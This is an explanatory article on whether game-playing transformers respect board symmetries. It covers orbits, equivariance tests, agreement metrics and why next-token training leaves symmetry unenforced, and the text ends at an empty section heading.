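# Do game-playing transformers learn the symmetries of the board?

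## Board symmetries and what it means for a model to respect them

Many board games have board symmetries, which are rotations or reflections of the board that leave the rules unchanged. Rotating a tic-tac-toe grid by ninety degrees turns its rows into columns, but three in a row still wins, and the best move rotates with the grid to a different square. Human players learn this early. Someone who has worked out how to answer an opening in one corner does not work it out again for the other three.

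This is much less certain for a neural network. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, and nothing in their standard design corresponds to a board. A transformer trained on games may play well from one position and badly from the same position rotated 90 degrees. If so, it has learned something narrower than the game. Board games are convenient for testing this because their rules determine exactly which inputs should count as equivalent.

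### Eight symmetries and their orbits

A square board has eight rotations and reflections: the identity (which leaves everything where it is), the quarter turns clockwise and anticlockwise, the half turn, the left-right and top-bottom reflections, and the reflections in the two diagonals. They form a group, because any two in succession have the same effect as one of the eight, and each has an inverse among the eight. It is called the dihedral group of the square, and is written D4 in some texts and D8 in others.

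*Exploiting symmetry in variational quantum machine learning* (2022) generates the whole symmetry group of the tic-tac-toe board from one quarter turn and one flip. It groups the nine squares into three classes, because the symmetries move corners only to corners and edges only to edges, and leave the centre in place. X therefore has nine possible first moves, but only three are distinct up to symmetry.

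The orbit of a position is the set of all positions that the symmetries turn it into. An orbit usually has eight members, but it has fewer if the position looks the same after a rotation or reflection. For example, a lone X in a corner does not change when the board is reflected across the diagonal through that corner, so its orbit has four members, one for each corner. The size of the orbit times the number of symmetries that leave the position unchanged (counting the identity) always equals eight.

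Tic-tac-toe is small enough to list completely. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, who trained language models on the game and tested them over every position, count 5,478 reachable positions in 765 orbits:

| Orbit size | Symmetries that leave the position unchanged | Orbits | Positions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | the empty board |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | X in two opposite corners, O in the centre |
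| 4 | 2 | 141 | 564 | a lone X in a corner |
| 8 | 1 | 612 | 4,896 | X in a corner, O on the edge square beside it |

Nearly nine in ten positions belong to a full orbit of eight, so a player who fully used symmetry would have about a seventh as many positions to learn.

### Equivariance and invariance

A game-playing model usually outputs a policy, a value, or both. The policy gives a probability p(a | s) to each move a in position s. The value is a single number that estimates how the game will turn out. The symmetries should act on the policy and the value differently.

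Write g for one of the symmetries, g·s for the transformed position and g·a for the transformed move. A policy is equivariant if

p(g·a | g·s) = p(a | s)

for every symmetry, position and move. If a model gives the top-left corner a probability of 0.6, then after a clockwise quarter turn of the position it should give 0.6 to the top-right corner. The idea is an old one in computer Go: *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) already contains the expectation that a network's predicted move should reflect along with the board. A value, on the other hand, should be invariant, v(g·s) = v(s), because a won game is still won when one turns the board round.

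Invariance and equivariance are easy to confuse, but an invariant policy would play badly. If it recommended the top-left corner, it would still recommend that corner after the board was rotated, even if the rotation had moved an opponent's piece there.

Carroll (2020), in *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games*, describes equivariance and invariance with one formula, N(gx) = g′N(x), where N is the network, g transforms the input and g′ transforms the output. Invariance is the case where g′ leaves the output unchanged. For Connect Four, the training procedure in *BRExIt* (2022) adds a mirrored copy of each example, swapping column 1 with column 7, 2 with 6 and 3 with 5. The move probabilities are mirrored along with the position, so they are equivariant, and the value stays the same, so it is invariant.

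One has to choose g′ with care. In tic-tac-toe or Othello a move is just a square, so moves transform in the same way as squares, but a chess move also has a direction. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, represented chess moves as an 8×8×73 block of numbers. The 8×8 part gives the square a piece leaves, and most of the 73 layers stand for a compass direction and a distance. Carroll points out that mirroring this block from left to right, like a picture, gives the wrong result. A move north-east from b1 becomes a move north-east from g1, when it should become a move north-west. If a test makes this mistake, a model that respects the symmetry will appear inconsistent.

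When a position is itself symmetric, an equivariant policy must also give equivalent moves equal probability. If g leaves s unchanged, the equation reduces to p(g·a | s) = p(a | s). On the empty tic-tac-toe board, for example, all four corners must have the same probability. A program that always opens in the top-left corner therefore breaks equivariance, though its choice of corner doesn't make its play any worse.

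A trained network is unlikely to satisfy the equivariance equation exactly unless its designers have built the symmetry in. *Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (Carroll, 2020), the dissertation behind the paper, calls equivariance "approximate" when the equation holds only roughly, for instance as an observed regularity. For ordinary transformers, the question is how closely the equation holds.

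### Which games have which symmetries

Tic-tac-toe and Go have all eight symmetries of the square. In Connect Four the pieces fall, so the only symmetry besides the identity is left-right reflection.

Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games*, discuss symmetries that hold only if the players also swap colours. In Breakthrough, a race between pawns that only move forwards, a top-to-bottom flip needs this swap. In Hex, each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. A half turn of the board preserves both goals, but a reflection in either diagonal of the rhombus exchanges them, so it also needs a colour swap. The paper also gives a reason not to count shifts of the board as symmetries. In Reversi, which is essentially Othello, the corners are especially important, so the same pattern of discs can be worth more near a corner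 than away from one.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the AlphaZero paper, classes the rules of chess and shogi as asymmetric. That is right for chess as a whole but too strong for many of its positions. According to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), the orientation of a chessboard matters only because pawns move in one direction and a king can castle with a rook that is still on its original square. The board's symmetries therefore hold in positions with no pawns and no castling rights.

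*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which each symmetry holds in chess. The colour swap flips the board from top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece, passes the move to the other side and exchanges the two sides' castling rights. It is the only equivalence that holds in every position, though it is not strictly a board symmetry because it changes the pieces as well as the squares. The left-right mirror is valid only when neither side has castling rights, because it puts the kings on the d-file, from which they cannot castle. The half turn requires a position with no pawns and no castling rights. Such a position has all eight symmetries, since the remaining pieces move alike in every direction.

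Whether the value should change under the colour swap also depends on how the program reports it. Chess programs often score a position from White's side, in hundredths of a pawn. If White is 25 ahead in the original, Black is 25 ahead after the swap, so the score goes from +25 to −25. A program that scores from the viewpoint of the side to move should give both positions the same score. Hu and colleagues warn that mixing the two conventions is a common error.

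### How a game reaches a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary text, a token is a word or part of one. The network computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. To train a transformer on a board game, someone has to decide what the tokens are, and that decision determines how rotating the board changes the network's input.

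The simplest input format is a transcript, a list of moves with no picture or table of the board. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained to continue Othello games with legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58. Square C4 lies directly below B4, but the network starts from random weights and receives no information about that. Chess games can also be written as transcripts in Portable Game Notation, where a game might begin 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6.

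A second option is text that describes a single position. Nagar and Tan gave their models tic-tac-toe boards either in words, row by row, or as a grid of typed characters. In chess the usual form is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the ranks from top to bottom, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. A symmetry then becomes an edit of the string, and some edits are much more drastic than others. Take a white rook on a1, a white king on g1 and a black king on e8:

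- original: `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R5K1`
- after a half turn: `1K5R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4`
- after a clockwise quarter turn: `R7/8/8/8/7k/8/K7/8`

The string for the half turn is the original read backwards. The quarter turn makes files into ranks, so pieces that shared a rank end up on separate ones and the counts of empty squares have to be recalculated. With no pawns and no castling rights, the three strings describe equivalent positions, though this is hard to see from the characters.

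The board can also arrive as an image, which a transformer typically cuts into small patches to use as tokens. The geometry is at least present in this input, but rotating the picture also turns the pieces upside down, so the result differs from a picture of the rotated position. A tester therefore has to move the pieces and draw the board again. AlphaZero, which was not a transformer, avoided the problem by taking the board as a stack of grids that record what stands on each square.

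### A worked example: Othello transcripts

A board symmetry relabels the move tokens in a game transcript. It replaces each token with the token for the square that the symmetry maps that move's square to, and it keeps the moves in the same order. Othello shows how this works and where it fails.

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues' notation uses letters for rows, counted from the top, and numbers for columns, which is the reverse of chess. Black moves first and starts with discs on D4 and E5, while White starts with discs on D5 and E4.

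Othello's rules for placing and flipping discs are the same in every direction, so they have all eight symmetries of the square board. Only four of these, the identity, the half turn and the two diagonal reflections, preserve the starting position. The quarter turns and the left-right and top-to-bottom reflections swap the positions of Black's and White's discs.

Black has four legal openings, C5, D6, E3 and F4, and the four surviving symmetries carry C5 to each of them in turn. After C5, which turns the disc on D5 black, White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. With the rows numbered 1 to 8 like the columns, the relabellings are:

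| Symmetry | Row r, column c goes to | C5 becomes | Replies C4, C6, E6 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | row r, column c | C5 | C4, C6, E6 |
| Half turn | row 9−r, column 9−c | F4 | F5, F3, D3 |
| Reflection in the diagonal A1–H8 | row c, column r | E3 | D3, F3, F5 |
| Reflection in the diagonal A8–H1 | row 9−c, column 9−r | D6 | E6, C6, C4 |

A reader can check on a board that White's legal replies to F4 are exactly F5, F3 and D3, and that the other rows are also correct. In the vocabulary, the half turn simply swaps word n with word 61−n, so C5 (word 21) swaps with F4 (word 40). Each diagonal reflection is also a fixed rearrangement of the 60 words, though a less regular one. Applying any of these symmetries to a complete legal game produces another complete legal game. Only the identity leaves the opening move in place, so every game belongs to an orbit of exactly four.

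Now try the clockwise quarter turn. It sends C5 to E6, and Black cannot open at E6, because no white disc there lies trapped between the new disc and another black one. The relabelled transcript is illegal at its first word. A quarter turn is a symmetry of Othello's rules and no symmetry of Othello's transcripts, so a model that fails to treat C5 and E6 alike as openings has made no mistake. (A quarter turn together with an exchange of colours does restore the starting discs, but then White would have to move first.)

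In other games too, a symmetry of transcripts has to leave the starting position unchanged. Tic-tac-toe and Go start from an empty board, so they keep all eight symmetries of the square. Chess from its normal starting position keeps only the identity, because the left-right mirror swaps the king and queen and the colour swap gives Black the first move. A symmetry test for a chess model therefore has to compare positions instead of relabelling whole games.

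Transcripts also differ from positions by recording the order of play. Suppose X takes the top-left corner, O the centre and X the bottom-right corner. A half turn leaves the board unchanged but swaps the two X moves in the transcript. A model that works from transcripts has to learn that both orders lead to the same position, which is separate from learning the symmetries of the board.

### Five things that "symmetric" can describe

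Claims about symmetry in this area are often hard to compare because the word can apply to the rules, a position, the training data, a model's outputs or its internal representation. In Othello, for example, the rules have eight symmetries, the starting position has four, and the position after the opening move C5 has only the identity.

Training data can be symmetric or lopsided whether or not the rules are symmetric. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games sampled uniformly from the tree of legal play. Under that procedure a game is exactly as likely as its three images, so the source of the data is symmetric, even though a finite sample will contain many games without their images. They trained another version on about 112,000 championship games, four fifths of a collection of some 140,000, and human players need not use the four openings equally often.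 In a further experiment, they broke the symmetry on purpose by removing every game that opens with C5.

Equivariance and invariance, as defined above, are properties of a model's outputs. One can test for them by feeding the model a position and its images under the board's symmetries and comparing the outputs, without knowing how the network computes them.

A network's outputs are a poor guide to whether it represents the board's symmetries internally. A lookup table of all 5,478 tic-tac-toe positions with the right probabilities for each would be perfectly equivariant, but nothing in it would represent rotation. Conversely, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations) might be able to tell which positions belong to the same orbit, even though the network chooses moves in those positions that do not correspond.

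## How to measure whether a model respects a symmetry

One can compare a model's outputs on a position and on its rotated copy without knowing the best move in either. This is a case of metamorphic testing, a method that software engineers use on programs whose answers are hard to check. The tester runs the program once, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, and runs it again. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online edition of a technical report from 1998, proposed deriving new tests in this way from tests that a program had apparently passed. The method needs no oracle, meaning a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls the first input the source test case, the changed input the follow-up test case, and the property that should link their outputs a metamorphic relation. Equivariance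 of a policy and invariance of a value are both metamorphic relations.

A violation proves that the model made at least one error. Suppose a position has exactly one best move and the tester doesn't know what it is. After a clockwise quarter turn, the best move is the same move, turned, so a model that picked the top-left corner before the turn should pick the top-right corner after it. If it picks the bottom-left corner instead, at least one of its two answers is wrong, but the tester can't tell which, and both may be. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because the model can pick a wrong move before the turn and the matching wrong move after it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* relies mainly on relations that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, even though such tests will miss some errors that looser ones might catch.

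### Agreement rate

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs of symmetric positions in which the model chooses corresponding moves. If m(s) is the move the model chooses in position s and g is a symmetry of the board, the moves correspond when m(g·s) = g·m(s). This test needs only the chosen moves, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

The result depends on how one counts agreement. If a model's moves correspond in seven of the eight orientations in an orbit and differ in the eighth, 21 of the 28 pairs agree, which is 75%. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) uses orbit same prediction, the number of orbit members that get the same prediction as the original. Here that is seven out of eight, or one out of eight if the original is the orientation that differs. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation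 on MCQ tasks* (2025), which studies multiple-choice questions with reordered options, uses a fluctuation rate that treats an item as unstable if even one answer changes. By that measure, the whole orbit fails.

A language model that samples its answers may also give different answers to an identical input. The obvious control is to ask the same question twice. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applies this control to several closed models on multiple-choice questions. Reordering the options changed their answers about as often as repeating the question in the same order did. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often under reordering. Hu and colleagues queried their chess models once per input, at the least random setting, and acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate this noise.

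### How much agreement accuracy produces by itself

A good player will agree with itself often simply because it is often right. Suppose a model finds the single best move with probability a in each orientation, its errors in the two orientations are independent, and they fall evenly on k wrong moves. Both answers are right with probability a², and then they correspond. Both are wrong with probability (1−a)², and then they correspond one time in k. A right answer never corresponds to a wrong one. This gives

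expected agreement = a² + (1−a)²/k

With a = 0.75 and k = 3, for example, the two terms are 0.5625 and 0.0208.

| Accuracy a | Expected agreement, k = 3 | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 58.3% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 90.3% | 90% |

This calculation treats the two positions as unrelated, yet the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time still agree on nine pairs in ten. An agreement rate of about 60%, roughly what Nagar and Tan measured in tic-tac-toe, would be close to the chance level for a model with 75% accuracy and far above it for a model with 50%. Two answers can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most 2(1−a), which gives the last column.

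Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use essentially the same formula to compare two different language models, and then rescale the result:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means the answers agree no more often than independent answers would, and a score of one means they always agree. If a model has 75% accuracy and 70% observed agreement, and independent answers would agree 58.3% of the time, its score is (0.700 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583), or about 0.28.

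The confound appears in real data. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports that answers change less often under reordering as accuracy rises. The rank correlation is −0.881 even among results where accuracy was too low to put an arithmetic limit on the number of changes.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, because some positions are hard in every orientation. A model that always solves half of the positions and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, with independent errors, has an average accuracy of 75%. Its expected agreement is 66.7%, the average of 100% and 33.3%. That is well above the 58.3% in the table, but the difference comes from how hard the positions are, not from symmetry. Agreement above the formula's value is therefore only weak evidence that a model uses symmetry. Agreement below it suggests that the orientation itself affects which positions the model gets right.

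One way around this is to look only at the errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares people with image classifiers on the pictures that both got wrong, and corrects for chance. For board games, we can take the pairs where both moves are wrong and count how often the wrong moves correspond. If errors were independent and spread evenly over k moves, they would correspond one time in k, however hard the positions were. This count can still be misleading when a model has a fixed habit. A tic-tac-toe program that always takes a free centre will make corresponding mistakes in all eight orientations, because every symmetry leaves the centre where it is. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) makes this point more generally, stating that high agreement on a wrong answer requires the model to put most of its probability on one particular wrong answer. Strong models also make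 few errors to study. At 95% accuracy with independent errors, both moves would be wrong in only about 25 of 10,000 pairs.

A perfect player chooses matching moves in every pair of symmetric positions with a single best move, even if it is only a lookup table, so agreement doesn't show that a model processes both positions the same way. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in networks that classify handwritten digits in four orientations. A network that learned from rotated training images reached 94.0% accuracy, against 94.6% for one with rotation invariance built in. The paper also compares the networks' saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced an answer, after turning them back to a common orientation. The maps from different orientations had an average similarity of 1.00 in the network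 with built-in invariance and 0.17 in the other, which had learned separate features for each orientation. Its invariance also deteriorated quickly on images unlike its training data, so unfamiliar positions make a better test than familiar ones.

Testing a network's internal activations for symmetry is difficult because nobody specifies how a rotation should act on them. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) use a test that doesn't require knowing this. They show that, in a finite discrete setting, equivariance requires the representations of an input and its transformed copy to determine each other exactly, and they test for that.

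### Positions with several best moves

The agreement formula assumes one best move, so it can penalise a program for how it chooses between equally good moves. On the empty tic-tac-toe board, a program that always opens in the top-left corner breaks equivariance without playing any worse. It scores 25% because only two of the eight symmetries (the identity and the reflection in the diagonal through that corner) leave the corner in place. A deterministic program would score 100% only by opening in the centre.

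*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) shows that the output of any equivariant function must have at least as much symmetry as the input. An equivariant model therefore cannot pick a single corner of an empty board, because one corner has less symmetry than the board. It can output the set of all four corners, or a policy that gives each corner a probability of one quarter. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), a survey, describes the same limit for models of physical systems, where several less symmetric outcomes can be equally valid.

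The policy that spreads its choice over the corners satisfies the equivariance equation exactly, but it scores no higher on the agreement test than the policy that always plays the top-left corner. If the tester draws one move from the equivariant policy in each of two orientations, the moves correspond one time in four. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish the two policies.

Ties also lower measured agreement in positions with no symmetry. A player that chooses at random between two equally good moves will pick matching moves in a position and its transformed copy only half the time, even if it never plays badly.

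Testers avoid both problems by keeping only positions with a unique best move. If a symmetry leaves such a position unchanged, it must also leave the best move unchanged, because otherwise there would be two. If the model's moves in a position and its transformed copy don't correspond, at least one of them is an error. Nagar and Tan therefore report these pairs separately and treat 100% as the score that a symmetry-respecting policy must reach. But positions with a unique best move are harder. Their best model found an optimal move in 62.1% of them, compared with 86.9% of positions that had several. The accuracy used in the agreement formula should therefore come from the same positions as the agreement rate.

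### Comparing probabilities

If the model reveals its probabilities, one can compare the whole policy. The tester runs the model on the transformed position, relabels each move with the inverse symmetry, and compares the resulting distribution q with the original distribution p. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)),

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Swapping p and q changes the result, so some papers use a symmetric version that combines both directions.

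Goel and colleagues give an example of what we miss by comparing only the chosen moves. If two options have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 in one run and 0.51 and 0.49 in another, the preferred option changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 in one run and 0.51 and 0.49 in the other, the preferred option stays the same, but the divergence is 0.62.

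*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) reports both kinds of measure for groups of 1,000 small image networks whose predictions are averaged. On handwritten digits, a group with symmetrically shaped filters gave the same prediction in 3.97 of 4 orientations on average, compared with 3.91 for a group with asymmetric filters. Agreement was almost equal, but the divergence was about twelve times larger in the group with asymmetric filters.

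Divergence also distinguishes the two players on the empty board. It is zero for the player that spreads its choice over the corners, and for the player that always opens top-left it is infinite under the six symmetries that move that corner. But a policy can have low divergence and still play badly, since one that gives every legal move the same probability is perfectly equivariant. Moskalev and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they trained networks to reduce a similar measure directly. The networks became less sensitive to input changes in general, and accuracy on the rotated digits fell to 87.9%.

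### Comparing values

For a value, one measures the gap |v(s) − v(g·s)|. The true value of the two positions is the same, so if the gap is d, at least one of the model's values is wrong by d/2 or more. Hu and colleagues write the average violation over a group G of symmetries as

E = average over s of (1/|G|) Σ (v(s) − χ(g)·v(g·s))²,

where the sum runs over the symmetries g, and χ(g) is −1 if g exchanges the colours and +1 if it does not. (This is for scores from White's side.)

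*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* takes the maximum gap, rather than the mean, over seven transformed copies of each chess position. The maximum will tend to exceed the gap for any single copy.

Missing scores matter even more. A language model may refuse to evaluate a position, or may announce a forced mate instead of giving a score, and Hu and colleagues leave such pairs out of their means. For one model and one transformation, 32 of 500 pairs remained. They recommend also reporting the share of all pairs whose scores are close, which they define as within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. But a model that calls every position equal would trivially get 100% on this measure.

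### Accuracy on a transformed test set

An easier test is to rotate the test positions and see whether accuracy falls. On positions with one best move, an equivariant model scores the same before and after rotation, so a clear drop proves that the model is not equivariant, but the lack of a drop is only weak evidence that it is.

Take 1,000 positions and a model with 75% accuracy whose successes before and after the rotation are completely unrelated. It will lose about 188 of its 750 correct answers and gain about 188 new ones. Accuracy stays at 75% although more than a third of the positions have changed from right to wrong or back. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a paper on language models that write checks for hardware designs, separates these effects. With L answers lost, G gained, B correct at the start and N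 in total:

- change in accuracy = (G − L)/N
- invariance failure = L/B
- any-flip rate = (L + G)/N

In the example these come to 0%, 25% and about 38%. Accuracy can even rise while a large share of the original successes disappears.

Sometimes a model can't fail the accuracy test. The complete list of tic-tac-toe positions contains every orbit in full, so rotating every position only reorders the list, and a deterministic model's accuracy can't change.

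### Holding out whole orbits

The measures so far compare a model's answers with each other. An orbit-level split changes the training data by putting each orbit entirely into either the training set or the test set. Nagar and Tan build one by writing all eight versions of each tic-tac-toe board as strings and labeling the orbit with the string that sorts first. They then assign each label, with all its boards, to training or testing.

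An ordinary random split usually puts siblings of the test boards in the training set, so the test boards are much less new than they look. If 80% of boards go into training, the probability that a test board from an orbit of eight has no sibling there is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. In Nagar and Tan's random split, every one of the 549 test boards had at least one sibling in training.

An orbit-level split therefore measures performance on positions that are new in every orientation. It does not directly measure equivariance, and the comparison with a random split is easy to misread. A model that treated all eight orientations as one position could benefit from the rotated and reflected copies in a random split and might well do worse on an orbit-level split, whereas a model that learned each orientation separately would get little from the copies and could score about the same on both. Nagar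 and Tan take the closeness of their two learning curves as a sign that the models made limited use of symmetry. But a model that played by general principles, such as completing any line of two, would also produce close curves, so the direct agreement test is still necessary.

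## Why next-token training does not enforce symmetry

A transformer can reach the lowest possible training loss on a board game without being equivariant. With some training data, it has to break the symmetry to reach that loss.

To see why, let x be the transcript so far and a the next move. Write p(a | x) for the share of games in the data where a follows x, and q(a | x) for the probability that the model gives to a. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln q(a | x) over the moves in the data. Adding and subtracting ln p(a | x) splits this average into two parts:

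L(q) = average over x of H(p(· | x)) + average over x of D(p(· | x)‖q(· | x))

H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures the uncertainty that remains even if p is known exactly. It can be substantial. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2017) used positions from 119,339 French tournament games. Players chose different moves on the same board so often that a perfect predictor would be right only 91.16% of the time. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but here it compares the model with the data, not with itself as in a symmetry test.

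The argument then has four premises:

1. The entropy depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence.
2. The divergence at a transcript x involves only the probabilities that the data and the model give after x. No term compares the model's prediction for x with its prediction for g·x.
3. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The lowest loss therefore requires q = p at every transcript in the support, which is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce.
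4. A transcript outside the support has zero weight in the average, so the loss is the same whatever the model predicts there.

The best possible model is therefore equivariant where the data's conditional distribution p is equivariant, but the loss guarantees this only when x and g·x are both in the data's support.

This argument doesn't apply to Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe models because they were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the moves a model makes instead of scoring its probabilities. They were rewarded for good moves and for using the required answer format, but neither reward compared a board with its mirror image either.

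*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three possible relations between a symmetric model and its data. Equivariance is "correct" for an input x and a symmetry g if g·x also occurs in the data and its right answer is the transformed answer for x. It is "incorrect" if g·x occurs but has a different right answer, and "extrinsic" if g·x never occurs. In next-token prediction, the right answer is the whole distribution p(· | x). Othello data can show all three relations, depending on where the games come from.

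### Randomly generated games

Othello-GPT's 20 million synthetic games are the simplest case. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes them as random play in which every legal move is equally likely. Li and colleagues instead describe sampling uniformly from finished games, which favours moves that leave more possible games to follow. Either way, p is equivariant, because a symmetry g maps the legal moves after x to the legal moves after g·x, and the games that can follow each move to the games that can follow its image. A perfect model of this data would therefore be equivariant too.

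Real networks make errors, and the loss does not depend on how those errors are spread over the orientations. If four orientations are equally common, a model with a divergence of 0.02 nats in each has the same loss as a model with 0.08 nats in one and zero in the other three (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The second model nevertheless plays one orientation noticeably worse than the rest.

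The larger the game tree, the more rotated images a finite sample of games will lack. In *Symmetry for 8x8 board games*, a programming forum post, Whittington counts about 28 million nodes in the Othello game tree within ten moves of the start, although he isn't yet sure his count is right. That is already more than the number of training games, and the tree is far larger later in the game, so the sample will almost never contain both a complete game and its rotated image. A network that simply memorised its training games would therefore make different predictions for a game and its image.

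Ties between moves lower the agreement rate, and in uniform-random play all legal moves are tied. A nearly perfect model therefore gives them almost equal probabilities, and tiny errors decide which one ranks first. Othello has about ten legal moves per position on average, according to Liskowski and colleagues, so if the errors in two orientations are unrelated, the top moves will correspond only about one time in ten.

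### Human games with a customary orientation

British Othello's *4 intro to openings*, a chapter adapted from a book by Brian Rose, explains that Black's four first moves are all the same in theory, but most experts always open on the same square. Rose recommends this because it makes familiar positions easier to recognise, and he himself plays f5. (He uses letters for columns and starts with the colours of the four discs exchanged, so f5 is not among the names C5, D6, E3 and F4 used above.) These are individual habits, so an archive of experts' games could still be fairly balanced if different experts preferred different squares.

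According to the British Go Association's *Etiquette, Attitudes & Advice*, Go players customarily make the first move of an even game in the upper right corner. *Game Playing Etiquette*, written for users of the online Go server KGS, calls for the lower right half of that corner. The board has four corners with two halves each, so a first move that follows the KGS rule and isn't on the corner's diagonal singles out one of the board's eight orientations. Both sources give rules of etiquette without counting games, so they don't show how lopsided Go records actually are.

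Suppose, using invented percentages, that players by custom begin 97% of Othello games with one particular opening and 1% with each of the three equivalent ones. An equivariant model must give each of the four openings a probability of one quarter. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data, gets a lower loss by giving 0.97 to the customary opening and 0.01 to each of the others.

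| Model | Loss on the customary opening | Loss on each other opening | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Calibrated | 0.030 | 4.605 | 0.168 |

The calibrated model's average loss, 0.97 × 0.030 + 0.03 × 4.605, is the entropy of the data, so no model can do better. The equivariant model's average loss is 1.218 nats higher on the first move of every game. If the custom were weaker, with shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the difference would be only about 0.05 nats.

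The calibrated model would do very badly on a symmetry test at the starting position, even though it models both the data and Othello correctly. The divergence between its policy and a rotated copy of that policy is about 4.4 nats.

Wang and colleagues prove a related lower bound on classifier error. A classifier that must give one label to a whole orbit does best by choosing the label with the most data in that orbit, and it is wrong on the rest. In their example, a symmetry exchanges two inputs that have different labels and carry 40% and 30% of the data, so the error is at least 30%.

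*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) measures how unevenly a dataset represents different orientations by applying random symmetries to half of the examples and training a classifier to tell the transformed half from the untouched half. If all orientations are equally common, the classifier can't do better than 50%. For an orbit of four orientations with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the paper's formula gives a best possible accuracy of 86%, close to the maximum of 87.5% for data that contain only one orientation. In Othello, one can count the openings directly, but the classifier would also work on positions from the middle of games.

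Even if players favour one opening, their later moves can still be symmetric. Suppose White answers all four openings in the same way up to symmetry, and the same holds for every later move. Then p is equivariant everywhere after the first move, even though one orientation has 97 times as many games as each of the others. This matters for Othello-GPT because its vocabulary has no start-of-game token. Without one, the model can't predict the opening, so its first prediction is White's reply.

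The best possible model would then be equivariant on everything it predicts. Training would still push a real model much less to get the rare orientations right, because an error after a rare opening counts for 1/97 as much as the same error after the customary one. If Li and colleagues' roughly 112,000 championship training games had these invented shares, about 109,000 would begin with the customary opening and about 1,100 with each of the others. Players who choose unusual openings might also play differently afterwards, in which case p would not be equivariant even after the first move. Liskowski and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistency in early moves to players' personal habits.

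### Orientations that never appear

If every game in an archive began with the same opening, the archive would contain only one member of each orbit. Lawrence and colleagues call such data canonicalized. They distinguish orientations that carry information, as when turning a 6 makes it a 9, from orientations that are only a convention of whoever recorded the data, as with some crystal structures. The orientation of a customary Othello opening is only a convention.

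In such an archive, the loss still constrains the model's prediction of the opening itself. The starting position occurs in every game, so the best model gives the three absent openings a probability of zero. But the loss doesn't constrain the model's predictions after an absent opening. A model that played perfectly there would have the same training loss as one that chose squares at random, provided they made the same predictions on the transcripts in the archive. For example, the loss on Li and colleagues' training set without the C5 games doesn't determine what a network does after C5. That depends on what the network carries over from the other openings, which can't be predicted from the loss alone, although a theory of kernel methods, described later, predicts it in some cases.

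The same point appears in research on networks with built-in symmetry. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three kinds of equivariance, argues that forcing a network to be symmetric on inputs outside the data doesn't increase its error and may help it learn. Wang and colleagues later showed that it can also do harm. Although these inputs don't contribute to the loss, constraining the network's behaviour on them isn't necessarily harmless, because the same weights determine its behaviour on familiar inputs.

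Hu and colleagues interpret their chess results in a similar way, though they did not fit a model to them. Chess positions appear in the training text in their usual orientation, and the results are consistent with models that evaluate these positions well but rotated copies badly. Rotated positions may be rare in the training text rather than absent, in which case the loss would still weakly constrain how the model evaluates them.

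### The advantage of averaging

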